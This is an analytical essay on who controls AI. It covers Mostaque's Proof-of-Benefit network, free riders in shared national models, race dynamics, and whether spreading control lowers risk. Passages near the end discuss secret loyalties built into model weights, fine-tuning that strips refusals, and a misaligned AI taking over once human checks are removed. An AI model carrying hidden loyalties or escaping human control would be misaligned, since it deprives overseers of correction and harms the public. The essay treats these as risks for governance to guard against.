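The network mints new coins only when a block includes a receipt for useful work, which Mostaque calls Proof-of-Benefit. Four kinds of work qualify at launch: answering users' requests, training models, preparing data and coordinating AI agents. An automatic test scores the work, and the receipt is valid if the score reaches the pass mark for that kind of work. The other Champions also sign the receipt.

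A Champion that suspects fraud can demand the evidence behind a receipt. Sentinels then rerun the test, and if they confirm the fraud, the network destroys the reward and takes part of the cheat's stake. This could catch invented results and inflated scores. But the Champions would be grading each other's work, and all of them would profit if the tests became easier.

A receipt's required fields record the work, its type, its score, its producer and the time, but not whether anyone needed the work. So a Champion could have its own software ask a million pointless questions, answer them well and collect coins. Rerunning the test would find nothing wrong, because the software really did the computing. Coordinating agents earns coins only if a project uses at least three parallel tasks, which would reward splitting up a job that one agent could finish.

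After the hand-over, the Oracle Council could raise the pass marks or redefine benefit with ten of its fifteen votes. Each member would be an AI agent that assigns research to other agents before voting, and human overseers would sign the result. If all fifteen agents used the same open-weight model, they would probably share many of its mistakes, so ten votes might reflect little more than one opinion. The design doesn't specify who chooses the overseers or what happens if they refuse to sign.

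### The people who admit the newcomers

A company that wanted to become a Champion would have to put down a stake, prove what hardware it has and wait a week for public objections. A majority of Sentinels would then have to approve it. The existing stakeholders elect the Sentinels, so the Champions could keep out a competitor by choosing Sentinels that would reject it.

Mostaque's partial answer is that the Sentinels are open-source programs and the admission rules are meant to be objective. A rejected applicant could rerun the program and show that it had made a mistake. That would help if the rules left no room for judgement, but the stakeholders would still choose which version of the program to run.

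The coin schedule makes this more worrying. The first 210,000 blocks create 50 coins each, and the reward then halves every 210,000 blocks. The total is

50 × 210,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million coins

Half of all the coins that will ever exist come from the first 210,000 blocks. Mostaque expects slightly more than 99% of the coins to be in circulation after about twelve years. That takes seven periods of 210,000 blocks, so each would last about 21 months. Half the coins could therefore exist in less than two years, when there might still be only twelve Champions.

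Mostaque wants coins issued quickly so that ownership can spread before better hardware makes people more unequal. But coins go to those who do certified work, who at first would mostly be the Champions with large data centres. Citizens could earn small amounts by lending their devices. Unless the treasury gave away a large share, the early Champions would probably gain a lasting advantage in stake, and so in the elections for Guardians.

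### What citizens can vote on

Citizens get an account, an agent and a daily allowance, but the chapter on governance gives them no vote. Only a Champion, a Guild or a Sentinel can propose a change to the settings. Citizens can inspect the records, and they have thirty days to react before an approved change takes effect. By Ostrom's principles, the network would do well on monitoring and nested layers but fail on collective choice. It also has no obvious place to appeal, although Guardians can reduce a citizen's access by lowering their status if their agent repeatedly requests forbidden material.

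A citizens' vote would be hard to add securely. Each person is allowed only one account, but creating one requires no identity check, so somebody could create a thousand accounts and cast a thousand votes. Preventing this would require every voter to prove that they are a unique person, which Mostaque makes optional to protect privacy.

Mostaque's governance chapter does not include the "Living Constitution Assembly" of randomly selected jurors that *Intelligent Internet* (OYM Research, 2026), a review on a site about decentralised AI, attributes to the design. Such an assembly would be a considerable improvement.

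In *Master Plan (open source, not so secret 🤷🏾)*, Mostaque predicts that people will object that governance can't scale and that users will game the agents. He replies that people also doubted private rockets and electric cars. This doesn't answer the objection, since neither depended on strangers governing something together.

Existing token organisations are a better guide to who ends up in control. In 2022, the analytics company Chainalysis looked at ten large ones and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that a small number of accounts also held most of the votes in Compound, Uniswap and ENS, but that they rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted.

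The finding about overturned votes is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only proposals that reached a vote. People may not propose something they expect the largest holders to defeat. Concentrated voting power can also do little harm for years and then matter a great deal in one dispute over money.

### What runs today, and who runs it

No part of this network was running in spring 2026. Posts on Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* up to May announced AI agents, medical and search models, and tools for working with data, but no test network, coin or Champion. In April, OYM Research also found no blockchain, coin or timetable for a test.

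The organisation behind the project, L42 Ltd, is an ordinary private company. Its *Privacy Policy*, from February 2026, states that it trades as Intelligent Internet and operates under English law. CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, a page of company data, lists fifteen employees, one director and one owner with a stake of at least 75%. It names neither the director nor the owner, but OYM Research identifies Mostaque as the sole director. According to CorpSignals, the company's last accounts show current assets of £263,331, which is very little for a company that plans a new currency and a worldwide network of data centres.

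Many start-ups have one person in charge, and somebody has to build the first version. But the promised move to shared control currently depends on the goodwill of the person in charge. At Stability AI, Mostaque gave up on shared control after about a week.

OYM Research counts nine models and twenty datasets from Intelligent Internet that anyone may download, alter and share. Nobody has a vote on what the company does next, but users of its published models are less dependent on it because they can keep their copies and develop them independently if they dislike its decisions.

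### Openwashing

Openwashing means presenting an AI system as open while holding back what others would need to check, rebuild or control it. Garrido-Merchán, who takes the idea from Widder and colleagues, argues that sharing only one layer of the AI stack is fragile. If a company publishes a model's weights but keeps the training data secret, and most people use the model on a few companies' computers, those companies lose little power.

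Meta has called its Llama models open source, but it hasn't published the training data, and the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask its permission. The licence rule hardly affects a university in Chile, but without the training data, Latam-GPT's owners can't find out what went into the Llama model they built on.

The Intelligent Internet has a milder version of the same problem. Mostaque promises that anyone will be able to rebuild the whole system from source. According to OYM Research, however, the company makes its models by fine-tuning Qwen3, which belongs to a Chinese model family whose unknown contents he had complained about. The company publishes its own training data, so others can repeat the fine-tuning, but they can't repeat or inspect Alibaba's original training of Qwen3.

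The company could hardly afford to train a comparable model from scratch, so using Qwen3 isn't dishonest in itself. It becomes a problem when a government or school takes "open" to mean "fully inspected". Before adopting a model, it should ask separately for the weights, the training data, the code and the licence, and ask who decides what goes into the next version. Apertus does very well on published materials, but its users have no vote on its future.

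### Charters, boards, audits and the right to leave

A charter is the easiest safeguard to set up. A speech cooperative could require three-quarters of its members to approve any sale of the data, and limit its leaders to two terms. Term limits most directly address the entrenched leadership that Shaw and Hill found in wikis, although a small language community may have only two people able to lead. Somebody also has to interpret the charter, for example to decide whether a ban on "commercial use" applies to a private hospital. And a parliament can override the charter with a new law unless the courts protect the community's right to organise.

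An independent board can stop leaders from breaking the charter if the organisation can survive the board's decision. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company needed its staff and its investor to keep operating. A community that depends on one engineer or one donor could face the same problem.

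Audits help members detect capture early. The auditor should answer to the members and have the right to publish its findings, because an auditor the managers choose has a reason to please them. The Intelligent Internet's Sentinels would have this conflict of interest, since the Champions use their stakes to elect them. Auditors can check accounts, access logs and who voted, but nobody can reliably prove that a model's weights contain no hidden behaviour. Outsiders would also have to trust the Guardians about datasets that stay encrypted, because in Mostaque's design only the Guardians check these for duplicates and contamination.

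Members' strongest protection is the right to copy the system and leave, because they need no one's permission to do so. If a cooperative's leaders sell out, the other members can take the latest weights and code and start again, which programmers call forking. Even the threat of forking can restrain leaders who need their members.

Forking is less useful when members can't afford to run and maintain the copy. A fork also divides a small community, and both halves may end up with a worse model. In a token network, a fork usually also copies the record of who owns which coins, so the largest holders start with just as much power in the new network unless its founders cancel their coins.

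Letting every member leave with the full archive is also hard to combine with guardianship of data. Speakers gave their recordings to Te Hiku because they trusted it to refuse certain buyers. If any member could take the whole archive, a technology company would need to win over only one of them. A community could agree in advance that people who leave take the latest shared weights and their own recordings, but nobody else's. The new group could use the existing model at once, but would have to ask the other families again before training a better one.

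## How separate owners can coordinate

Owners who keep separate models still have to agree on some things. They may want to make their systems work together, share the cost of a model, accept the same safety limits, or respond jointly when something goes wrong. These four tasks require very different amounts of agreement.

| Task | What must be common | What can stay local |
|---|---|---|
| Making systems work together | Message formats, labels on data | Data, weights, rules on content |
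| Sharing costs | The budget, each member's share, who gets the result | Further training, running the model, prices |
| Agreeing safety limits | The limits, the tests, what counts as a breach | Stricter limits, penalties under national law |
| Responding to incidents | What counts as serious, contact points, reporting deadlines | Switching off, repairs, informing users |

Interoperability means that systems with different owners can exchange data or requests without special work. Suppose a broadcaster in Norway and a university in Finland each run a Sámi speech recogniser. A subtitling company can easily use both recognisers if they accept the same audio files and return text in the same form, and neither owner has to reveal its recordings or weights. Shared labels matter as much as shared formats, because if the Norwegian broadcaster marks a recording "not for training" and the Finnish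 software can't read that label, the software won't apply the restriction.

A common format is useful even if only half the owners adopt it, but one large owner who ignores a safety limit can endanger everyone else. The owners also have to measure the same way, or nobody can tell who has broken the limit.

Incidents are hard to handle because people build their own versions of a model. If someone found a hidden behaviour in Apertus, the Swiss team could publish a repair but couldn't install it in other people's versions. Every owner would have to hear about the flaw, know that their model was built from Apertus, and act. That requires a shared list of contacts and a record of which model came from which. Each owner should still decide when to switch off their own model, since only the owner, such as a hospital, knows what will stop working.

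Some people in the industry seem to favour sharing the expensive parts of AI development. In *The State of Sovereign AI*, Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 233 people for the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. When asked where global collaboration is most valuable, 59% chose foundation models and 59% chose data. The most common obstacles were a lack of resources (35%) and worries about intellectual property (34%). The foundation probably reached many people who already liked open source, so the survey is weak evidence of what governments would pay for.

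### Ten states and one open model

Suppose ten states would each get 30 units of value from a shared open model that costs 100 to build. Together they would gain 300, so the model is worth building. The states that contribute split the cost equally. But anyone can download the weights, so a state that pays nothing gets the same 30.

| Contributors | Each pays | Each gains | If one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
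| 10 | 10 | 20 | Nine still pay, and the leaver gains 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | Four still pay, and the leaver gains 30 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | Three would have to pay 33 each, so they give up and the leaver gains 0 |

With five contributors, each would do better by leaving, because the other four would still build the model. With four, nobody would leave, because the remaining three would each have to pay 33 for a model worth 30. The project would then end, and the leaver would lose its gain of 5.

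Four states may therefore pay for all ten. This is still a poor basis for a project, because every state would rather be one of the six that pay nothing. Each may wait for others to volunteer, and no state gains by starting alone.

One remedy is to give members something extra, such as time on the shared chips or a say over the training data. If this is worth 12 to each member and costs nothing to provide, the members of a group of ten would stay, since each would save only 10 by leaving. But a group of three may not grow. Each member would now pay 33 for benefits worth 42, while a fourth state would have to pay 25 to gain only the extra 12, so it would stay outside. The same benefit can therefore sustain a group of ten or a group of three, depending on how many join at the start.

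Another remedy is to make access conditional on membership. Members could use the model immediately, while everyone else would wait a year for the weights, by which time the model would be worth only 15 to them. In a group of ten, a member gains 20 by staying and 15 by leaving, so it stays. Excluding outsiders completely would give members an even stronger reason to stay, but the model would no longer be open, and a single leaked copy would remove the incentive. A delay is a reasonable compromise, though it makes the poorest countries wait.

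Real states differ in size and need, and one that valued the model at more than 100 would pay for it alone. Switzerland in effect did this with Apertus, which was fairly cheap to build. Few countries could afford to build and give away a model that rivals the best commercial ones.

### Four designs for a shared project

| | Airbus for AI | Oxford Martin blueprint | CERN-like laboratory | Open non-aligned stack |
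|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies or labs chosen by ten or more middle powers | "Bridge powers" with talent and chips but too little scale | States | Any interested country |
| Funding | Public investment, guaranteed purchases, public computers | Money, chips, data or staff, in agreed amounts | Shares based on national income | No fixed contributions |
| Voting | Undecided | Undecided; states oversee appointed managers | One vote per state | None |
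| Who holds the weights | National bodies own their adapted versions | Founders decide; probably licensed to members | The laboratory, and the public if it publishes them | Everyone |
| Hardest unsolved point | Governments favouring their own firms | Reaching the frontier with American chips | Publishing a model that may be dangerous | Paying for upkeep |

The European governments behind Airbus pooled their aircraft industries because none could compete with Boeing alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, Japan and Spain do the same with their AI companies and public labs. The shared company would pretrain models, pool chips and give programmers a single interface for using the models in their software ("one API, not twenty"). National bodies would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. A first version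 would need ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing, because it would use existing open models.

National projects have few users, a real weakness that the proposal addresses. In mid-2025, Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% of the market in France. But Airbus is an imperfect precedent, as Tan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Unlike aircraft, some AI models can be downloaded for free, and a new model stays competitive for months rather than decades.

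They also advise against permanent national quotas, which would put political favour ahead of a good product. However, Airbus gave each country a part of the aircraft to make, with wings in Britain and fuselages in Germany, and membership benefits like this keep states paying. The company would have to offer another benefit or accept some of the inefficiency that quotas bring. Starting with four labs rather than twenty, as they advise, would make quick decisions easier, but the example of the ten states suggests that a small group could stay small.

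*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose lead drafter works at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more ambitious. It projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. If ten members split the cost equally, each would pay about $2 billion for the cluster alone. These figures extrapolate from past growth rates, and the projection comes with a warning that its method has significant limitations.

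Members would get licences and access in proportion to what they contribute. This conditional access would deal with free riders better than an open release would, but poor members would get less of the model.

Abecassis and colleagues reject the cheaper plan of waiting for open weights. They expect security agencies to stop companies from publishing the most capable models, which would widen the gap between those models and open ones. Their argument about talent is less convincing. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left for American companies long ago, many of whom may not want to return.

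Chips are the larger problem. The project would need American ones, which the US government could withhold, much as its order of June 2026 cut off Claude Fable 5. In *The Moonshot*, written just after that order, Leicht (2026) argued that if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington unreliable, only owning a frontier system gives real sovereignty. He added that middle powers aren't set up to build one, and that their best hope is still to negotiate secure access to American models. As another way around the cost, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that the EU and other middle powers pool money for research into new kinds of AI. A breakthrough could reduce the need for chips, but there is no guarantee of one.

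CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, charges its member states according to national income and gives each one vote. It publishes its scientific results for everyone, while jobs and supply contracts go mainly to members. This combination is probably the best existing answer to the free-rider problem. Several groups have proposed versions of a "CERN for AI" with different rules. Tan and colleagues object that research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products people use. Publishing a frontier model, unlike publishing a physics paper, could also help criminals. If an AI laboratory of this kind kept its model weights secret, it would be much less open, and the host country could seize the weights.

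Sharing an open AI stack requires the least agreement between owners. In Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), Martin Tisné argues that countries should share the parts of the stack that can be shared and own those that can be owned. He borrows the term "non-aligned" from the states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. Countries would use common open models and tools, invest in trusted local data, and meet through platforms such as Current AI, a partnership launched in Paris in 2025. He considers models close to a commodity for most public uses, so he sees little need for a joint frontier project.

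This design suits a language board or a health ministry better than the others because either could join without paying or asking permission. But Tisné himself complains that volunteers maintain many critical parts of open-source AI almost without funding. Others benefit from their work without contributing, as when four states pay for ten.

### What governments have agreed and funded

Governments have signed many statements about shared AI, but none of the main ones funds a joint frontier model. The broadest came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

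The signatories of the New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The charter is voluntary and non-binding. So is the Global AI Impact Commons, through which countries can copy each other's successful uses of AI, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* explains. Rivals could all sign the declaration because it imposed no obligations on them. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the summit set up no means of enforcement, and looks to a United Nations dialogue in Geneva to provide one.

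At the same summit, the United States presented a competing offer. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, the offer would connect partner countries' leading AI companies to the American AI stack and help with financing. A small country may find this easier than a joint project with other small countries, but it deepens the dependence that such projects are supposed to reduce.

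American-led cooperation on supplies has also grown. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity under Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure chips, minerals and energy for AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that in November, the United States and nine partners agreed to set up working groups on supply chains, security and AI adoption.

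Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the November agreement and a more cautious statement led by Norway and Finland. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the support of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could help verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels. Leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting in October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). The statement is not yet binding, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain didn't sign it.

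Smaller groups have agreed on more practical work. In April, Britain said it would work with France, Germany, Canada and others on AI security and publish advice on testing models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In November, Britain and Norway said they would explore cooperation on computing and have their AI testing bodies exchange methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) only makes recommendations to ministers, which include a common Nordic and Baltic AI market with harmonised rules.

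The EU has come closest to sharing a large cost. After leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, the president of the European Commission said that about €30 billion should become available for seven "gigafactories", or very large AI computing centres (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). Not all of the money is in place, and Stanciuc reported that the plan had stalled (*EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). A year earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories by 2027. Even if the EU builds the centres, countries could share them without committing to share a model.

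Plans for incidents are at an earlier stage. Before the Dublin meeting, Finland and Estonia asked for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had proposed a team of security-cleared evaluators and national contact points for cases where a company loses control of its model. A contact network would be a sensible place to start because it is cheap and members gain from it even if others contribute little.

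### The race model

Agreeing on safety limits is harder than sharing costs if each owner fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of this problem in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

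A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because of how each team weighs the risk. Cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger only matters to the team if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field.

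The table applies the model's equations with μ = 1. It shows the chance of disaster under different amounts of knowledge.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility has a large effect. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, reducing hostility from 0.4 to 0.1 removes the danger altogether. Knowledge of capability increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, which pushes stronger teams to take risks too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader cuts safety just enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it, so the leader can be careful only if its lead is large. In this table, the danger is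 lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but that order can reverse when capability matters more and precautions put a team at relatively little disadvantage.

### Do national projects fit the model?

Most national and community projects aren't in this race. The National Library of Norway doesn't lose if Switzerland releases a better model first, and a Sámi speech recogniser won't transform the world. The race model fits leading American and Chinese developers much better, and perhaps also South Korea's proposed frontier programme and the Oxford Martin blueprint.

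Even among those, some assumptions hold better than others:

- One winner takes everything. This is doubtful, since rivals have often caught up within months, but it becomes more plausible if AI speeds up its own development.
- Safety costs speed. Testing does delay a release. But Abecassis and colleagues expect hospitals and banks to pay for reliable AI, in which case some precautions would help a team to compete.
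- Teams dislike each other's victories. Hostility is probably low between Canada and Norway and much higher between the United States and China.
- Teams know where their rivals stand. Open weights and public benchmarks reveal a good deal, though companies keep their unreleased models secret.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. This is the weakest assumption, because a careless team in tenth place may be able to do serious harm alone.
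- Teams can't make binding agreements. The model shows what happens without them, so it gives no reason to think that they would fail.

A multinational project could raise or lower the danger, depending on what it replaces. If hostility is 0.4 and teams know nothing, adding a consortium to a race between two countries raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 17%. If the consortium instead replaces ten separate frontier projects, the number of teams falls from twelve to three and the chance drops from 79% to 17%. The first case seems more realistic, since few middle powers are near the frontier today. The precise percentages mean little, but supporters of a consortium should explain why it wouldn't just add a competitor. One possible answer is that members would accept outside inspection and offer it to the leaders in exchange for the same.

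### Checking limits across many owners

Such an exchange works only if outsiders can check that owners keep their promises. Large training runs are the easiest to check. If recent chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, would take about 32,000 of them three months and draw tens of megawatts. Few organisations could hide a site that size, and inspectors could check the owner's records against chip sales and electricity use.

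Spreading training over many places makes a limit on it harder to enforce. A hundred sites with 320 chips each would look like ordinary data centres, although training methods that tolerate slow connections lose some efficiency. A limit on training also misses smaller models that improve through better methods. Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models presumptively apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Even Apertus, one of the largest public projects, falls below that threshold.

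Inspectors can check tests before a model is released if they have access to the model itself. Owners may refuse because the inspectors could steal secrets or the results could embarrass them. Security-cleared evaluators, as in Hungary's proposal, would partly address the risk of theft. But a test covers only one version of the model on one day, and the owner can retrain it later. An inspector who doesn't control the computers can't easily prove that the tested weights are the ones in use.

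Limits on the use of downloaded weights are nearly impossible to verify. Fine-tuning on a few rented chips can remove a model's refusals, and outsiders have no way to detect it. If a hundred communities held copies, inspectors would need permanent access to every machine that might run one. Few supporters of community ownership would accept this, since it would give the inspectors power over every community.

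A jointly owned laboratory would make verification easier than separate projects do, because members' own staff would work there and could read the same logs. This advantage would end once members took copies of the weights home, because the others would again have to trust them. States that want to share a frontier model and enforce limits on it would therefore probably have to use it through a common service and give up their power to run and alter it alone. With models for translation, subtitles or archive search, they can keep their own copies and agree on little more than formats and whom to contact when something breaks.

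## Whether spreading control lowers or raises risk

Diffusion of control means that more independent parties can run, alter or direct capable AI. It makes some kinds of harm less likely and others more likely. Suppose each holder of a powerful model has a 10% chance of acting badly over some period, whatever the others do. With one holder, the risk of serious harm is 10%. With five, the risk depends on how many of them must act badly for the harm to occur.

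Some harms require most of the holders. For example, a government that wants to read everyone's conversations may need help from most of the country's AI providers. At least three of the five would have to act badly:

P(three or more) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Other harms require only one holder, such as an attack on hospital computers or help with making a biological weapon. To avoid these, all five have to behave:

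P(one or more) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The last column of the table shows how low each holder's chance of acting badly must be to keep the second risk at 10%.

| Holders | Harm that needs a majority | Harm that any one can cause | Chance each holder would have to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% | 2.1% |
| 25 | Less than 0.001% | 93% | 0.4% |

The 10% figure is invented, but the two risks move in opposite directions for any probability below 50%. People who fear tyranny and people who fear terrorism can agree on all the facts and still disagree about spreading control, because the first group is usually thinking of harms that need many helpers and the second of harms that need only one person.

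### Holders who are alike, unequal or able to fight back

Real holders aren't independent. They may have adapted the same base model, which can give them the same flaws, or they may answer to the same foreign ally. Suppose there is an even chance that all five behave alike and an even chance that they act independently. The risk of a harm that requires a majority rises from 0.9% to 5.4%, while the risk of a harm that any one holder can cause falls from 41% to 25%. If all five always behave alike, they are in effect a single holder, and both risks are 10%.

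The holders are also unequal. Suppose one has 60% of the computing power and the other four have 10% each. A harm that needs more than half of the computing power now depends on the large holder alone, so its risk is back to 10%. Any of the five can still attack a hospital, so that risk stays at 41%. This is the worst combination so far, and it resembles a world with a few leading companies and many owners of smaller models.

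Defence lowers the risk. If the other holders stop four out of five attacks, each holder's chance of a successful attack falls from 10% to 2%, and the risk from all five together is 9.6%. That is slightly below the 10% risk from a single holder whom nobody can resist. But defenders have to stop a larger share of attacks as the number of holders grows. With a hundred holders, they would have to stop about 99% of attacks to keep the risk at 10%.

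### Seizing power with AI

The most serious harm that diffusion might prevent is a seizure of power by a small group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which can be broken into four premises:

1. Anyone who seizes a country has needed many helpers, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do much of the helpers' work.
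3. A few leaders of a company or government could control that AI. They might openly make it loyal to themselves, secretly build in a loyalty that others can't see, or keep the most capable systems for their own use.
4. If several independent groups had comparable AI, they could notice the attempt and resist it.

History supports the first premise. In August 1991, the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The second premise is a forecast about systems more reliable than any yet tested in such a role. The third premise is easier to believe, because nobody can yet prove that a model's weights contain no hidden behaviour, and companies already keep some models for themselves or for selected customers.

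Concentrating control could also make it easier for a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, to take over. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other humans to keep it under control. This is only a forum comment, but the reasoning is sound, because a general who replaces his officers with software also loses the people who could have switched the software off.

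The fourth premise is the weak one for national AI. If a hundred governments each ran their own model, none could easily dominate the others, but the citizens of each country would still face a single holder of control over AI. Some rulers might use AI to depend less on reluctant soldiers and clerks. To prevent a coup at home, a country needs to divide control among several holders, such as a parliament, courts, regional governments and independent companies.

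Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and several groups that can check one another to have access to the strongest capabilities. They don't ask for everyone to have the weights. Publishing the weights could undermine the training against coups, because a ruler who downloads a model can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

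### Single points of failure

A system that everyone relies on can fail everyone at once, as Claude Fable 5 did after the US order of June 2026. If its customers had used fifty different models on fifty sets of machines, one order could not have stopped them all. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this resilience among the benefits of open weights. Concordia AI, Brian Tse's AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. Z.AI benefits from a favourable view of openness, although the framework would also restrict what the company may release.

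Having fifty copies of one model protects against losing access to it, but not against a flaw that all the copies share. Tse and colleagues warn that a shared flaw can cause failures in many places at once. A single host has an advantage here because it can fix a closed model for all its customers overnight, while each owner of an open copy has to install the fix separately.

Local owners can also make a model less safe by accident. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. A language board that fine-tunes a model on folk tales and radio transcripts may therefore end up with one that is more likely to explain how to make a nerve agent. The board should repeat the original safety tests after fine-tuning, but small projects may not know they need to.

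A model that one company keeps to itself can still be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. But a stolen frontier model would pose much the same dangers as a published one, possibly without any of the precautions that a developer takes before a release.

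This counts against concentration, but also against a club of nations that each keep a copy of a secret frontier model. If each of ten laboratories had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 18%.

### Defence before offence

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to keep the benefits of spreading control while limiting the damage each holder can do. He argues that societies stay free more easily when attacking is harder than defending, as in mountainous Switzerland. He therefore wants inventors to speed up technologies that favour the defender, such as vaccines, air filters against airborne disease, secure software, and tools for checking information. He thinks people could then live safely beside powerful neighbours without a world government.

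Buterin wants to raise the share of attacks that fail. His argument holds only if people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, defenders can get the defensive ones in time, and someone pays for them.

There is some evidence that AI can help with defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Big Sleep, a Google system that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Some defenses, such as air filters and vaccines, are also fairly hard to turn into weapons.

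The distinction is much less clear for software, because the same program can find security holes for a hospital or a blackmailer. According to a study cited in the same report, attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and AI may increase it. There is also very little evidence on how well most protective measures work against AI. These measures benefit everyone, including people who didn't pay for them, so individual companies and governments tend to spend too little on them. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting society came to at most £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

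Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In a sequel published in January 2025, he suggested that the largest AI chips could be made to run only if several international bodies signed their approval every week. Approval would cover all the chips or none, so the signatories would have a central power to slow AI down in an emergency but couldn't use it to direct AI development or target one country.

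Some societies can also defend themselves better than others. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a release is too dangerous depends partly on how well the receiving society can absorb the harm. But a developer who releases weights makes them available to every society at once. A model that is tolerable for a country with well-funded security teams could be dangerous for a hospital running ten-year-old software in a poorer country, and the hospital has no vote on the release.

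### The unilateralist's curse

More holders can lead to more mistakes, even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. If each member relies on their own judgement, the group will take the step too often, because only one member needs to be too optimistic. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), whose race model showed a similar danger among competitors, compares this to an auction. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

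Suppose five laboratories have the same model, and publishing it would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each laboratory independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%, and with ten laboratories it is 82%. The table compares four rules for the five laboratories, including how often they would publish a model whose true value is +1.

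| Rule | Harmful model comes out | Beneficial model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may publish | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
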